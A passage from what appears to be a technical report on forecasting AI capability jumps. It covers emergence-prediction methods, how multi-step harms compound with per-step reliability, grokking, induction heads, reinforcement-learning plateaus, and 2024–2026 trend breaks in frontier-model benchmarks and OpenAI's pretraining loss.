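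Comparisons across many models and benchmarks look much more regular. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between how badly 31 models predicted text and how well they did on 12 benchmarks. Such a correlation can be accurate without predicting when one particular ability will appear, which a developer deciding on safeguards needs to know.

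### Forecasting a jump

Wei's challenge was to predict exact success from smaller models. Researchers have since met it in part.

One method is to give weak models a great many attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, had models attempt each problem until they solved it, up to 100,000 times, and so could measure success rates of about one in 100,000. From the way loss falls with the number of parameters N, they derived

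success rate ≈ e^(−cN^(−α)),

where c and α are positive constants for the task. This is the p^L formula again, written in terms of model size. They fitted it to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with some help from the models' loss on reference answers, and predicted the results of a model with 2.4 billion.

The researchers' best forecast was on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and the model achieved 5.990%. On a task that asks for the name of a film represented by emojis, they predicted 0.31% and the model achieved 0.26%, an error of 19%. They increased the training data in proportion to model size, so the target model took only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model used to fit the forecast. The method does not yet work for multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses hide small improvements.

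Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples, and on five of them success accelerated faster than the formula allows. A chain of steps cannot explain this acceleration. The researchers prove that if each step follows the formula, the whole chain follows it or improves more slowly, because the easy steps soon stop improving and further progress depends on the hardest one. They tentatively suggest that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one becomes dominant as the model grows. Multiplying probabilities therefore accounts for many steep curves but probably not these five, which the researchers regard as hard to predict.

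A second method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, noticed that a fine-tuned model rises above chance at a higher loss than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning data moves the starting point further towards weak models. They described performance as flat until the loss reaches a value E and rising in a straight line afterwards, with

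E = k × (log D)^α + C,

where D is the amount of fine-tuning data and k, α and C are constants that they fitted to the results. They fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, then worked backwards to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. The answer is the loss at which future models should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that scored at or near chance, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The forecast could still be good when the largest model in the fit had much less compute than the first model to succeed at the task: 4.3 times less for MMLU, 3.9 times less for GSM8K, 2.3 times less for a grammar test and 1.9 times less for a test of common sense. If frontier training compute keeps growing tenfold every 1.2 years, those gaps would give four to nine months of warning. That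 would be enough time to write new tests and strengthen some safeguards, but perhaps not to build a security programme from scratch.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The researchers estimated that the family would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion.

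Fine-tuning results also matter directly for risk. If a few hundred examples can bring out a dangerous ability, anyone who can fine-tune the model may already be able to use that ability, even if the model does badly with an ordinary prompt.

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues forecast results across larger gaps in training compute. They had Pythia models attempt 128 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks many times and measured how often at least one of k attempts was right. On GSM8K, training compute predicted the largest model's results reasonably well if the fit included a model trained with at least a hundredth as much compute. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the fit needed a model with about a thirtieth as much. With fewer attempts, the typical error was about 10% of the logarithm of the success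 rate, so a true rate of 1% would typically be forecast as between 0.6% and 1.6%.

They also tried predicting success from the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution. The fitted relationship hardly changed even when they used only models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, although the forecasts were no more accurate overall. This probability is close to the smooth substitute that Wei asked for, but someone has to write a correct solution before it can be measured. For a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster would also have to predict the probability itself.

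*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) predicts when an ability will appear in a particular training run. Howe watched for known internal precursors in small networks and recorded each forecast, with a range of uncertainty, before the data existed. To measure false alarms, Howe built 33 models that could not acquire the ability because of their design or training data. In one public model family, the precursor had formed at an early checkpoint where the ability was still absent. But the method covers only small models and abilities with known precursors, and no one has identified precursors for the dangerous abilities that safety frameworks name.

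All four methods, like the forecasts by Ruan and colleagues, work only for abilities that somebody has thought to test. The methods that rely on pretraining loss also miss any gains from reinforcement learning.

### Smooth skill, abrupt harm

Some harms happen only if every step succeeds, just as exact match gives credit only if every token is right. For example, a cyberattack might take 50 steps and fail if any step goes wrong. The column for 50-token answers then gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds. As the reliability of each step rises from 0.95 to 0.99, that chance rises from under 10% to about 60%. A developer could plot the reliability of single steps instead and get a smooth line, but the same number of attacks would succeed.

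Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps it can manage with an overall success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% reliability per step, the task can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9%, 693. Doubling the length from 64 steps to 128 requires raising reliability only from 98.9% to 99.5%. A smooth metric can therefore hide a jump as easily as a harsh one can create it, because a benchmark of short tasks would barely register that improvement.

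Their experiments show how much a short test can miss. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best one, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, and smaller ones failed sooner.

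Step reliability was also not constant. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes later, and larger models were no less prone to this. The simple formula can therefore overestimate how far a model will get. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not carry out four steps in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100 and OpenAI's GPT-5 more than 2,100. Those models are now old, but their results show that a change in training can extend the length of task a model can complete far more than a single-step test would suggest.

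An attacker's opportunities to retry matter just as much. Suppose an attack has 50 steps and a model completes each with a probability of 0.90, which gives it a 0.5% chance of completing them all. If its software can detect a failed step and repeat it once, the probability of completing each step rises to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and the chance of completing all 50 rises to 61%, with no change to the model. If the attacker can only restart the whole attack, 100 independent attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success. A test that allows no retries would give 0.5% in both cases.

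Other harms grow gradually. A fraudster who sends thousands of messages does not need all of them to work, and a model that makes each message 10% more effective leads to roughly 10% more victims. When a chain of steps includes one that is very hard, success depends almost entirely on that step. Before deciding whether a smooth metric is reassuring, evaluators therefore have to work out how many steps the harm needs, which of them are hard, and whether the attacker would notice a failure and be able to recover.

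For a long and fragile chain, the smooth metric is most useful as a warning. In the 50-step example, the attack has a 5% chance of success when step reliability reaches 0.942 and a 50% chance at 0.986. A developer that wants its safeguards ready by 0.942 can track step reliability across successive models and estimate when it will reach that level, long before the full attack succeeds often in tests. Ordinary progress might cover the gap between the two points, which is less than five percentage points, in one or two releases.

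The forecast will be rough because the formula magnifies errors. If a developer predicts a step reliability of 0.98 and is off by up to one percentage point, the attack's chance of success could be anywhere from 22% to 61%.

A good forecast also keeps a jump trigger from firing. If the developer used the formula to predict that success on the full attack would rise from 8% to 61%, that result isn't a surprise, even though the model has become far more dangerous. A level trigger on the full attack would still fire.

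## Grokking and other sudden changes during training

Most experiments on metrics compare finished models of different sizes. When a single network improves suddenly during training, researchers can instead compare checkpoints (copies of the network saved along the way) from just before and just after the change. Comparing them is a good way to find out whether a jump in a score reflects a change inside the network.

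### Grokking

The best-known example is grokking, a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after a network has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named it in *Grokking* after seeing it in a transformer with about 400,000 parameters. The largest current models have more than two million times as many.

The network had to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, which works like a clock. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 90 + 10 = 3. One table was for division, where 1 ÷ 2 = 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which equals 1 modulo 97. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol that didn't indicate its order or size. The researchers trained the network on half of the entries and tested it on the rest.

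Accuracy on the training half reached nearly 100% in under 1,000 steps, where a step is one update of the parameters. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million to reach the same level. Someone who stopped at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

The researchers deliberately chose extreme settings for this example to show how late the improvement can come. The two accuracy curves rose almost together when the network had more training data, but the delay grew quickly as the data was reduced. On another task, when the network had about 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the typical wait by 40–50%. On some complicated operations, the networks never got beyond memorising in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

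### What changed inside the network

A year later, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explained how such a network solves its task. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon fitted the training pairs, but its accuracy on the other pairs took about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to reach nearly 100%.

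The network adds by rotation. Imagine the 113 numbers spaced evenly around a circle. Turning by the angle for a and then by the angle for b gives the angle for a + b, and a total that goes past the starting point wraps round, as modular addition requires. The network first turns each number into the cosine and sine of an angle,

a → cos(wa), sin(wa), with w = 2πk/113,

where the frequency k is the number of times that the sequence from 0 to 112 winds round the circle. It then combines the two inputs using a standard identity,

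cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and the same wrong answer averages only 0.28 across them.

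The researchers checked this explanation by deleting parts of the network's output. Loss rose significantly when they removed any one of the five frequencies, and fell by 70% when they removed everything else.

The same deletions gave them two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually before a visible jump. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain, so it falls as the rotation method takes shape. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs without those frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to depend on rotation instead of memory. Together they divide training into three phases:

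| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

A circuit is a group of parts in a network that together carry out a particular computation. The rotation circuit formed over about 8,000 epochs, during which ordinary tests showed no progress. The visible jump came afterwards, during cleanup, when the network gradually lost the memorised answers that had been spoiling its results on unseen pairs. It lost them because the researchers had trained it with weight decay, which constantly shrinks parameters, and the rotation method solves the task with smaller parameters than memorisation does.

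In some experiments, networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar restraint. But Power and colleagues' extreme example of grokking had no weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only cause. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists several other explanations, including the total size of the parameters and a late switch to learning new internal features.

The progress measures also have a practical weakness. The researchers identified the five frequencies from the finished network, and even then the measures could not predict when the jump would come. Another network may need different measures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit for the same task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes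 the circular features to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting parameters favour some features over others.

Whether grokking happens depends heavily on the set-up. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of algorithmic task where it was first seen. In their explanation, a network can fit its training examples with parameters of almost any size above some minimum, but does well on unseen examples only when its parameters are within a narrower range of sizes. A network whose parameters start out too large therefore fits the training examples early and generalises only once its parameters have shrunk.

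*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that grokking often looks striking on a plot of accuracy but less so on a plot of loss. In Nanda and colleagues' network, however, the loss on unseen pairs also fell suddenly.

### Induction heads

Language models read most of their pretraining text about once, so they have little opportunity to memorise a fixed set of examples and generalise from it much later. The best-studied sudden change in their training is a drop in training loss.

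In the Anthropic study *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. An attention head is a part of a transformer that lets it use earlier tokens when predicting the next one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If a story has already mentioned "the Dursleys" and the text now reads "the Durs", an induction head makes "leys" more likely. It normally depends on another attention head in an earlier layer, which records at each token which token came before it. The induction head uses these records to find the match.

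The researchers measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, which shows how much it benefits from earlier text. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats, the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. The probability the model gave to the correct token was typically at most 1.16 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th before the rise, and about 1.5 times as high after it. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve showed a small bump.

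There is good evidence that induction heads caused the improvement in small models. Single-layer models could not form these heads and did not make the jump. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough, single-layer models improved too, and deeper ones improved earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the benefit the models got from earlier text. The evidence is weaker for large models, because the researchers had as few as 15 checkpoints and did no removal tests.

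*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same link in a controlled task, where the model had to match an item to one of two labels in its prompt. The model first learned to choose between the two labels at random. Its loss then fell suddenly to almost zero as induction circuits formed, and it got 99.99% of the answers right.

A sudden change is not always an improvement, and it may not last. Olsson and colleagues' models became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" in text that had already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice, because the induction heads made another "Mrs Dursley" more likely. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* also cites work in which the ability to learn from the prompt appeared and then faded with further training.

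For large models, the window came only 1–2% of the way through training. The final benefit was about the same for every model with more than one layer, so testing only the finished models would have shown no jump between sizes.

### Identical models that learn different things

In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, where success depended on the random seed, the smallest models all failed. Some runs succeeded once the network had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, although most runs at those sizes still failed. A skill can therefore become possible at a much smaller size than the one at which it becomes likely. If a developer trains one model and finds that it lacks a dangerous ability, a second run at the same size could still produce it.

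In another experiment, small language models learned to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the rule of moving the main auxiliary verb to the front and a simpler rule based on word order, such as moving the first auxiliary. For "The dog that can swim does bark", moving the main auxiliary gives "Does the dog that can swim bark?", while moving the first gives nonsense. Among 80 models with six layers, most got every test question right and some got every one wrong. Models with three layers lacked the capacity to learn either rule properly, and their scores clustered around 70%.

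Pretraining loss may not reveal such differences. The retrained copies of Qwen had divided into two groups on exam questions, but Zhao and colleagues found that the copies' losses on the general training text formed a single smooth cluster.

### Catching a jump between two checkpoints

In June 2026, Vatsal Baherwani and four colleagues published *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, which shows what changes inside a language model when a capability appears suddenly. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. Each training run has 154 public checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart and the last at step 143,000.

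One task presents a string of digits from 1 to 9 and then the same string up to 8, so the correct next token is 9. The researchers counted a model as having the skill from the first checkpoint where it gave 9 a higher probability than any other token. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

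The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose abruptly between one checkpoint and the next. The researchers saw the same pattern on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

They then ran a patching test, which copies part of one network's internal activity into another. For each attention head, they recorded which earlier tokens it attended to at the checkpoint just after the jump, then forced the same head to use that pattern at the checkpoint just before the jump, on the same prompt. Patching the 16 heads that most raised the probability of the correct token, all at the same time, recovered most of the skill, although the rest of the network was unchanged. In the digit task, one of these heads attended to the previous token and another to the token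 to copy, and the model needed both.

The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of what it needed to use the right information, but its attention heads were not yet finding it. The grokking network had likewise developed much of what it needed before its score changed.

These results address part of Schaeffer and colleagues' critique, because the probability of the correct token is a continuous measure. But a rise from 0.01% to 1% would look flat on a linear axis, so a plot of probability can hide early progress. The patching test is better evidence, because it identifies a specific change in the network that accounts for most of the gain. One weakness is that the researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt. The test shows that the new attention patterns were enough to produce most of the skill, but not that these heads were the only ones that could have.

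Whether a change looks abrupt also depends on the spacing of the checkpoints. Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so 1,000 steps cover about two billion, or less than 1% of training. The probability could still have risen gradually over those steps.

### Why learning where to look can be sudden

Baherwani and colleagues also built artificial tasks in which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, the model saw 16 random bits (zeros and ones) and had to produce 16 more. Each new bit depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16. A model that finds only two of the three does no better than guessing, because the third can always reverse the answer. The loss therefore stays nearly flat until the model finds all three.

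Loss fell in a series of sudden drops, one each time the model learned the pattern for an output bit. On a harder version, in which each answer depended on eight bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the correct bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. In a second artificial task, longer inputs also led to longer plateaus, even though the rule stayed the same.

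This may explain jumps in skills that depend on finding a few relevant tokens in a long text. The researchers caution that their language models all had fewer than a billion parameters, that the skills were elementary, and that more sophisticated abilities may develop differently. They also distinguish their results from grokking, because the training loss itself drops suddenly in their experiments, whereas in grokking it levels off before performance on unseen examples improves.

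### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

Even when a skill appears suddenly on one example, the average over many examples can rise gradually. Baherwani and colleagues found that a model could learn to copy one string long before it could copy another, so averaging these separate jumps over enough strings would make progress look steady.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that pretraining as a whole works like this. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, called quanta, each of which it has either learned or not. Some are useful for many predictions and others for very few, and the model learns the most useful first. If the share of predictions that need the kth unit is proportional to

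k^(−(α + 1)),

where α is a positive constant, then the share that need a unit the model hasn't learned yet is roughly proportional to n^(−α) after it has learned n of them. If every unit reduces the loss by the same amount where it applies,

loss − lowest possible loss ∝ n^(−α).

The curve is smooth, although the model learns each unit all at once. Pythia's loss fell with model size at a rate corresponding to α ≈ 0.083. If the number of units grows in proportion to the number of parameters, doubling the model's size removes only about 6% of the loss that training could still eliminate.

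The theory also suggests how little a single skill can change the average loss. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000 and reduces the loss there by 2. The average then falls by 0.00002, which is about an hour's progress at the recent pace of improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss, 0.156 a year. Induction heads were visible in the loss curve because they help with all kinds of repeated text.

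To test the theory, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on a mixture of 500 odd-or-even puzzles, some much more common than others. The networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss across all the puzzles fell smoothly.

The results for real language were less clear. When the researchers compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on a few tokens dropped sharply at one size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several. They suggest that most predictions depend on many units, as a person's height depends on many genes. They tried to find the units by grouping tokens that affected a small model's parameters in similar ways. The sizes of the groups followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result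 is compatible with the theory but doesn't support it strongly.

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in separate units, and that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops may have been noise. Baherwani and colleagues later checked one of the units Michaud's team proposed, the ability to continue a numbered list, and found that it did appear abruptly during training.

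Researchers still use the theory, with reservations. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that it accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to estimate how much a larger model gains when new text runs out, on the reasoning that training on the same text again does not supply new rare skills.

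If the theory is right, a benchmark score will jump when the tasks depend on one unit, or on several that the model learns at about the same time, and will rise gradually when the model learns the units at different times. A forecaster could estimate when a skill will appear from how often it would help predict the training text, since the theory implies that a skill half as common takes about twice as many steps to learn. The forecaster would first have to identify the skill and estimate how often the text calls for it.

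### Phase transitions and delayed learning in language models

Many of these studies call a sudden change a phase transition. In physics, the term means an abrupt change in a system's large-scale behaviour at a critical value, as when water boils at a particular temperature. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for one in a network with 3.6 million parameters that learned to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. Several measures of its vocabulary changed together as its output went from fragments to recognisable words, but the loss curves showed no break. The study used one small network trained on one text, so the timing could be specific to that setup.

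"Phase transition" is usually an analogy when applied to neural networks. Hong and Hong cite a review that treats it as a metaphor, because a network in training is far from the equilibrium that the physical theory normally assumes. They also cite a more exact use of the theory, for a two-layer network learning modular addition, in which memorising and generalising are two competing stable states. For language models, the term often means only a sharp bend in a curve, which does not by itself show that the network has reorganised.

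*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes research in which models learning new facts quickly formed a rough, inefficient circuit, then refined it over a much longer period.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) claim in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* that grokking occurs in ordinary pretraining. They studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with seven billion parameters, and report "local" grokking. The model's loss levelled off on one group of texts, and its accuracy on related benchmark questions jumped some time later. The delay was longer for texts on which the loss levelled off later. They found nothing like the original pattern, in which a network fits nearly all of its training examples and later improves on nearly all of the test.

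The sharpness of those leaps is weak evidence of sudden change. Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered them correctly, so each group was bound to improve at about that checkpoint. They also focused on questions that the model eventually got right. With only ten checkpoints, each interval covers roughly a tenth of training. The delay is more interesting because it suggests that a model can keep improving at a task after its loss on related text has stopped falling.

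They found a possible reason inside the network. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised parts. Even after the loss had levelled off, similar texts took increasingly similar routes through these parts. The similarity of the routes correlated strongly with benchmark results and can be calculated without running a benchmark, but a correlation in one model is not yet a reliable warning signal.

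### Sudden gains during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce a plateau when a model rarely succeeds. A common method compares several attempts at the same problem, and the model learns nothing if they all fail, because none is better than the others. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Only about one problem in 625 then produces a successful attempt to learn from. Once the success rate per attempt reaches 5%, more than half of the problems do. Learning speeds up once the model starts to succeed, because each success makes further successes more likely.

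*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports this pattern in Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on artificial programming puzzles and on writing simulations of bouncing balls. The share of programs that passed every test stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly. Nemotron-14B showed the same pattern on another set of puzzles. When the researchers kept training Qwen3-4B on the puzzles, its performance eventually collapsed.

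The score here gives no credit for a program that passes most but not all of its tests, so part of the steepness may come from the metric. But in reinforcement learning the metric can also be the reward, and a model that gets no reward for partial success learns more slowly until it succeeds completely. The scoring rule then affects the model as well as the plot. The paper also uses "grokking" loosely, because the score that jumped was on the training problems, whereas in Power and colleagues' experiment the network had mastered those long before its score on unseen problems jumped.

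A theoretical study, *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), explains what can happen during the plateau when the training problems vary in length. The model masters the short problems first. Practice on them gradually improves its internal features long after its score on them has stopped rising, but its reward on longer problems stays near zero, so neither measure reflects the progress. Its accuracy on the longer problems then rises quickly from almost zero to nearly perfect.

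In some reinforcement learning, capabilities improve smoothly instead of jumping after a plateau. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that the ability to produce such answers improved early in training and generalised smoothly. Plateaus are most likely when a model almost never succeeds at first.

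A sudden gain may also come from an ability that the model already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training checkpoints of open models with rewards given at random. In eight runs from a checkpoint late in one model's initial training, accuracy on synthetic school mathematics problems rose from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 percentage points. Four of the runs accounted for most of this gain, reaching between 59% and 77.5%. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the training probably helped the model use knowledge it already had.

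The effect varied erratically across twelve checkpoints from that stage, from an average loss of 11.8 points to an average gain of 26.8. The average gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints, so a developer that tried this kind of training on a single checkpoint could easily have missed the ability.

### From training steps to model releases

All of these jumps happened during training, whereas risk categories apply to particular models. A jump during training can cause a jump between model sizes if larger models learn a skill sooner, as they did in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments. Suppose a small model would acquire a skill at step 200,000, a medium one at step 120,000 and a large one at step 60,000, but training stops at step 143,000 for all three. Only the medium and large models finish with the skill, so it seems to emerge at medium size. But the small model could have acquired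 it with more training, and the number of steps needed fell gradually with size.

Grokking supports this argument less directly. Power and colleagues showed that the number of training steps matters, but they kept the network size fixed, so they did not show that a larger network would suddenly gain an ability that a smaller one lacked. None of these experiments tracked a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer system, through the training of a frontier model. Such an ability probably depends on many skills, which could appear together or over several releases.

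The point in training at which a model gains a skill matters most for safeguards that must apply during development, like those for Astra. In the example, the large model has the skill for the last 58% of its training, so a developer that tests only the finished model will apply these safeguards too late.

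## Jumps and trend breaks in frontier models, 2024 to 2026

Developers keep the checkpoints of frontier models private, so outside researchers cannot compare a model just before and just after a jump. They rely on the scores of released models, which come out every few weeks or months, and on the occasional internal measurement that a company publishes. These data have shown several sudden changes since 2024. For most of them, researchers still disagree about whether the change was a jump, a faster trend or a quirk of the measure.

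### How a capability index is built

The usual method for building a capability index, item response theory, gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A program then finds the values that best reproduce the models' right and wrong answers, assuming that

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

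A model gets a question right half the time when its ability equals the question's difficulty. Old and new models can share a scale without taking the same test, as long as other models' results on overlapping tests link them. Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gives Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150 on the scale in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026).

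The formula also determines which gains count as equal. With a = 1, one more unit of ability raises a model's chance of answering correctly from 50% to 73% on a question that matches its ability, and from 95% to 98% on a much easier one. Progress that is "twice as fast" on an index is twice as fast in these units, and another formula could give a different ratio.

Individual models' scores are fairly uncertain. The data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* give Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At the recent pace of about 16 points a year, that interval spans about five months of progress. A single model would have to score far above the trend before anyone could be confident that it had jumped. A change of pace is easier to establish, because many models contribute to the estimate.

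### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI dates the first big change to April 2024, when the best ECI score began rising about 90% faster. It also estimates that growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, sped up by 40% starting in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a later METR update, describes a speedup more than twice as large, with the horizon's doubling time falling from seven months to about three and a half for more recent models.

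In April 2026, Epoch AI tested the speed-up more formally, using eight candidate curves and four metrics. One curve was a straight line. Another used one line for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a second line for all other models. A third allowed a single bend at the date that best fit the data. The other five steepened continuously, ranging from a nearly straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

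A more flexible curve will usually fit past data better, so the researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. They fitted each curve to the early results, measured its error on the later ones, then added another result to the fit and repeated the process. Their main measure was the error over the following six months.

Researchers found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023 on three metrics: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best across the three. Reasoning models jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as the others, so they produced both a jump and a trend break.

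The fourth metric, based on the WeirdML V2 programming tasks, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. But the series includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend could easily go undetected.

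The conclusions held under four ways of preparing the data, including one that filled in daily scores between record-setting releases so that a burst of releases could not be mistaken for faster progress. But the evidence for a jump is weaker than the evidence for acceleration. On individual metrics, several of the steepening curves, which are smooth and have no jump, predicted about as well as the two lines.

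It is also unclear what caused the change, because within a few months developers expanded reinforcement learning, gave models more computing time for each answer and had them write out their reasoning. Epoch AI uses "reasoning" as a rough label for all three.

The three accelerating metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is therefore easy to apply, so they are not independent evidence of acceleration. Hacking may also have followed the faster trend, since it is easy to check whether a program has broken into a computer, but dangerous skills that are harder to check, such as giving good advice on laboratory work, may not have.

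Time horizons are also an uneven measure of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for models hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with a fairly small gain in ability, while a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. Both increases are tenfold and look identical on METR's chart.

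The human times are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in them and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were much less stable, so, as with ECI, the trend is better established than any one model's place on it. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress at one doubling every three and a half months.

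### A break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The next big change was in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, according to the lines that Cotra and Denain fitted with a colleague at METR. OpenAI published the loss figures in November 2026. They start with GPT-3.5 and measure loss on a fixed sample of code from OpenAI's own codebase. Pachocki, who also proposed limits based on such figures, acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood.

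Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by about 0.117, which reduces perplexity by 11%. The same improvement would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The ratio between the two rates depends on how one draws the trend lines. METR puts the new rate at roughly four to ten times the old one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site. The fit with two straight lines excludes OpenAI's newest internal model.

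Five years sounds large mainly because the earlier trend line was almost flat. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Model capabilities improved rapidly over that period, and nearly all of the improvement came from work done after pretraining.

GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, does not fit the line for the flat period. It had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026, so part of the steep decline only brought OpenAI's main models back to a level the company had already reached. A chart of the best loss to date would show an earlier drop and a smaller break in 2026.

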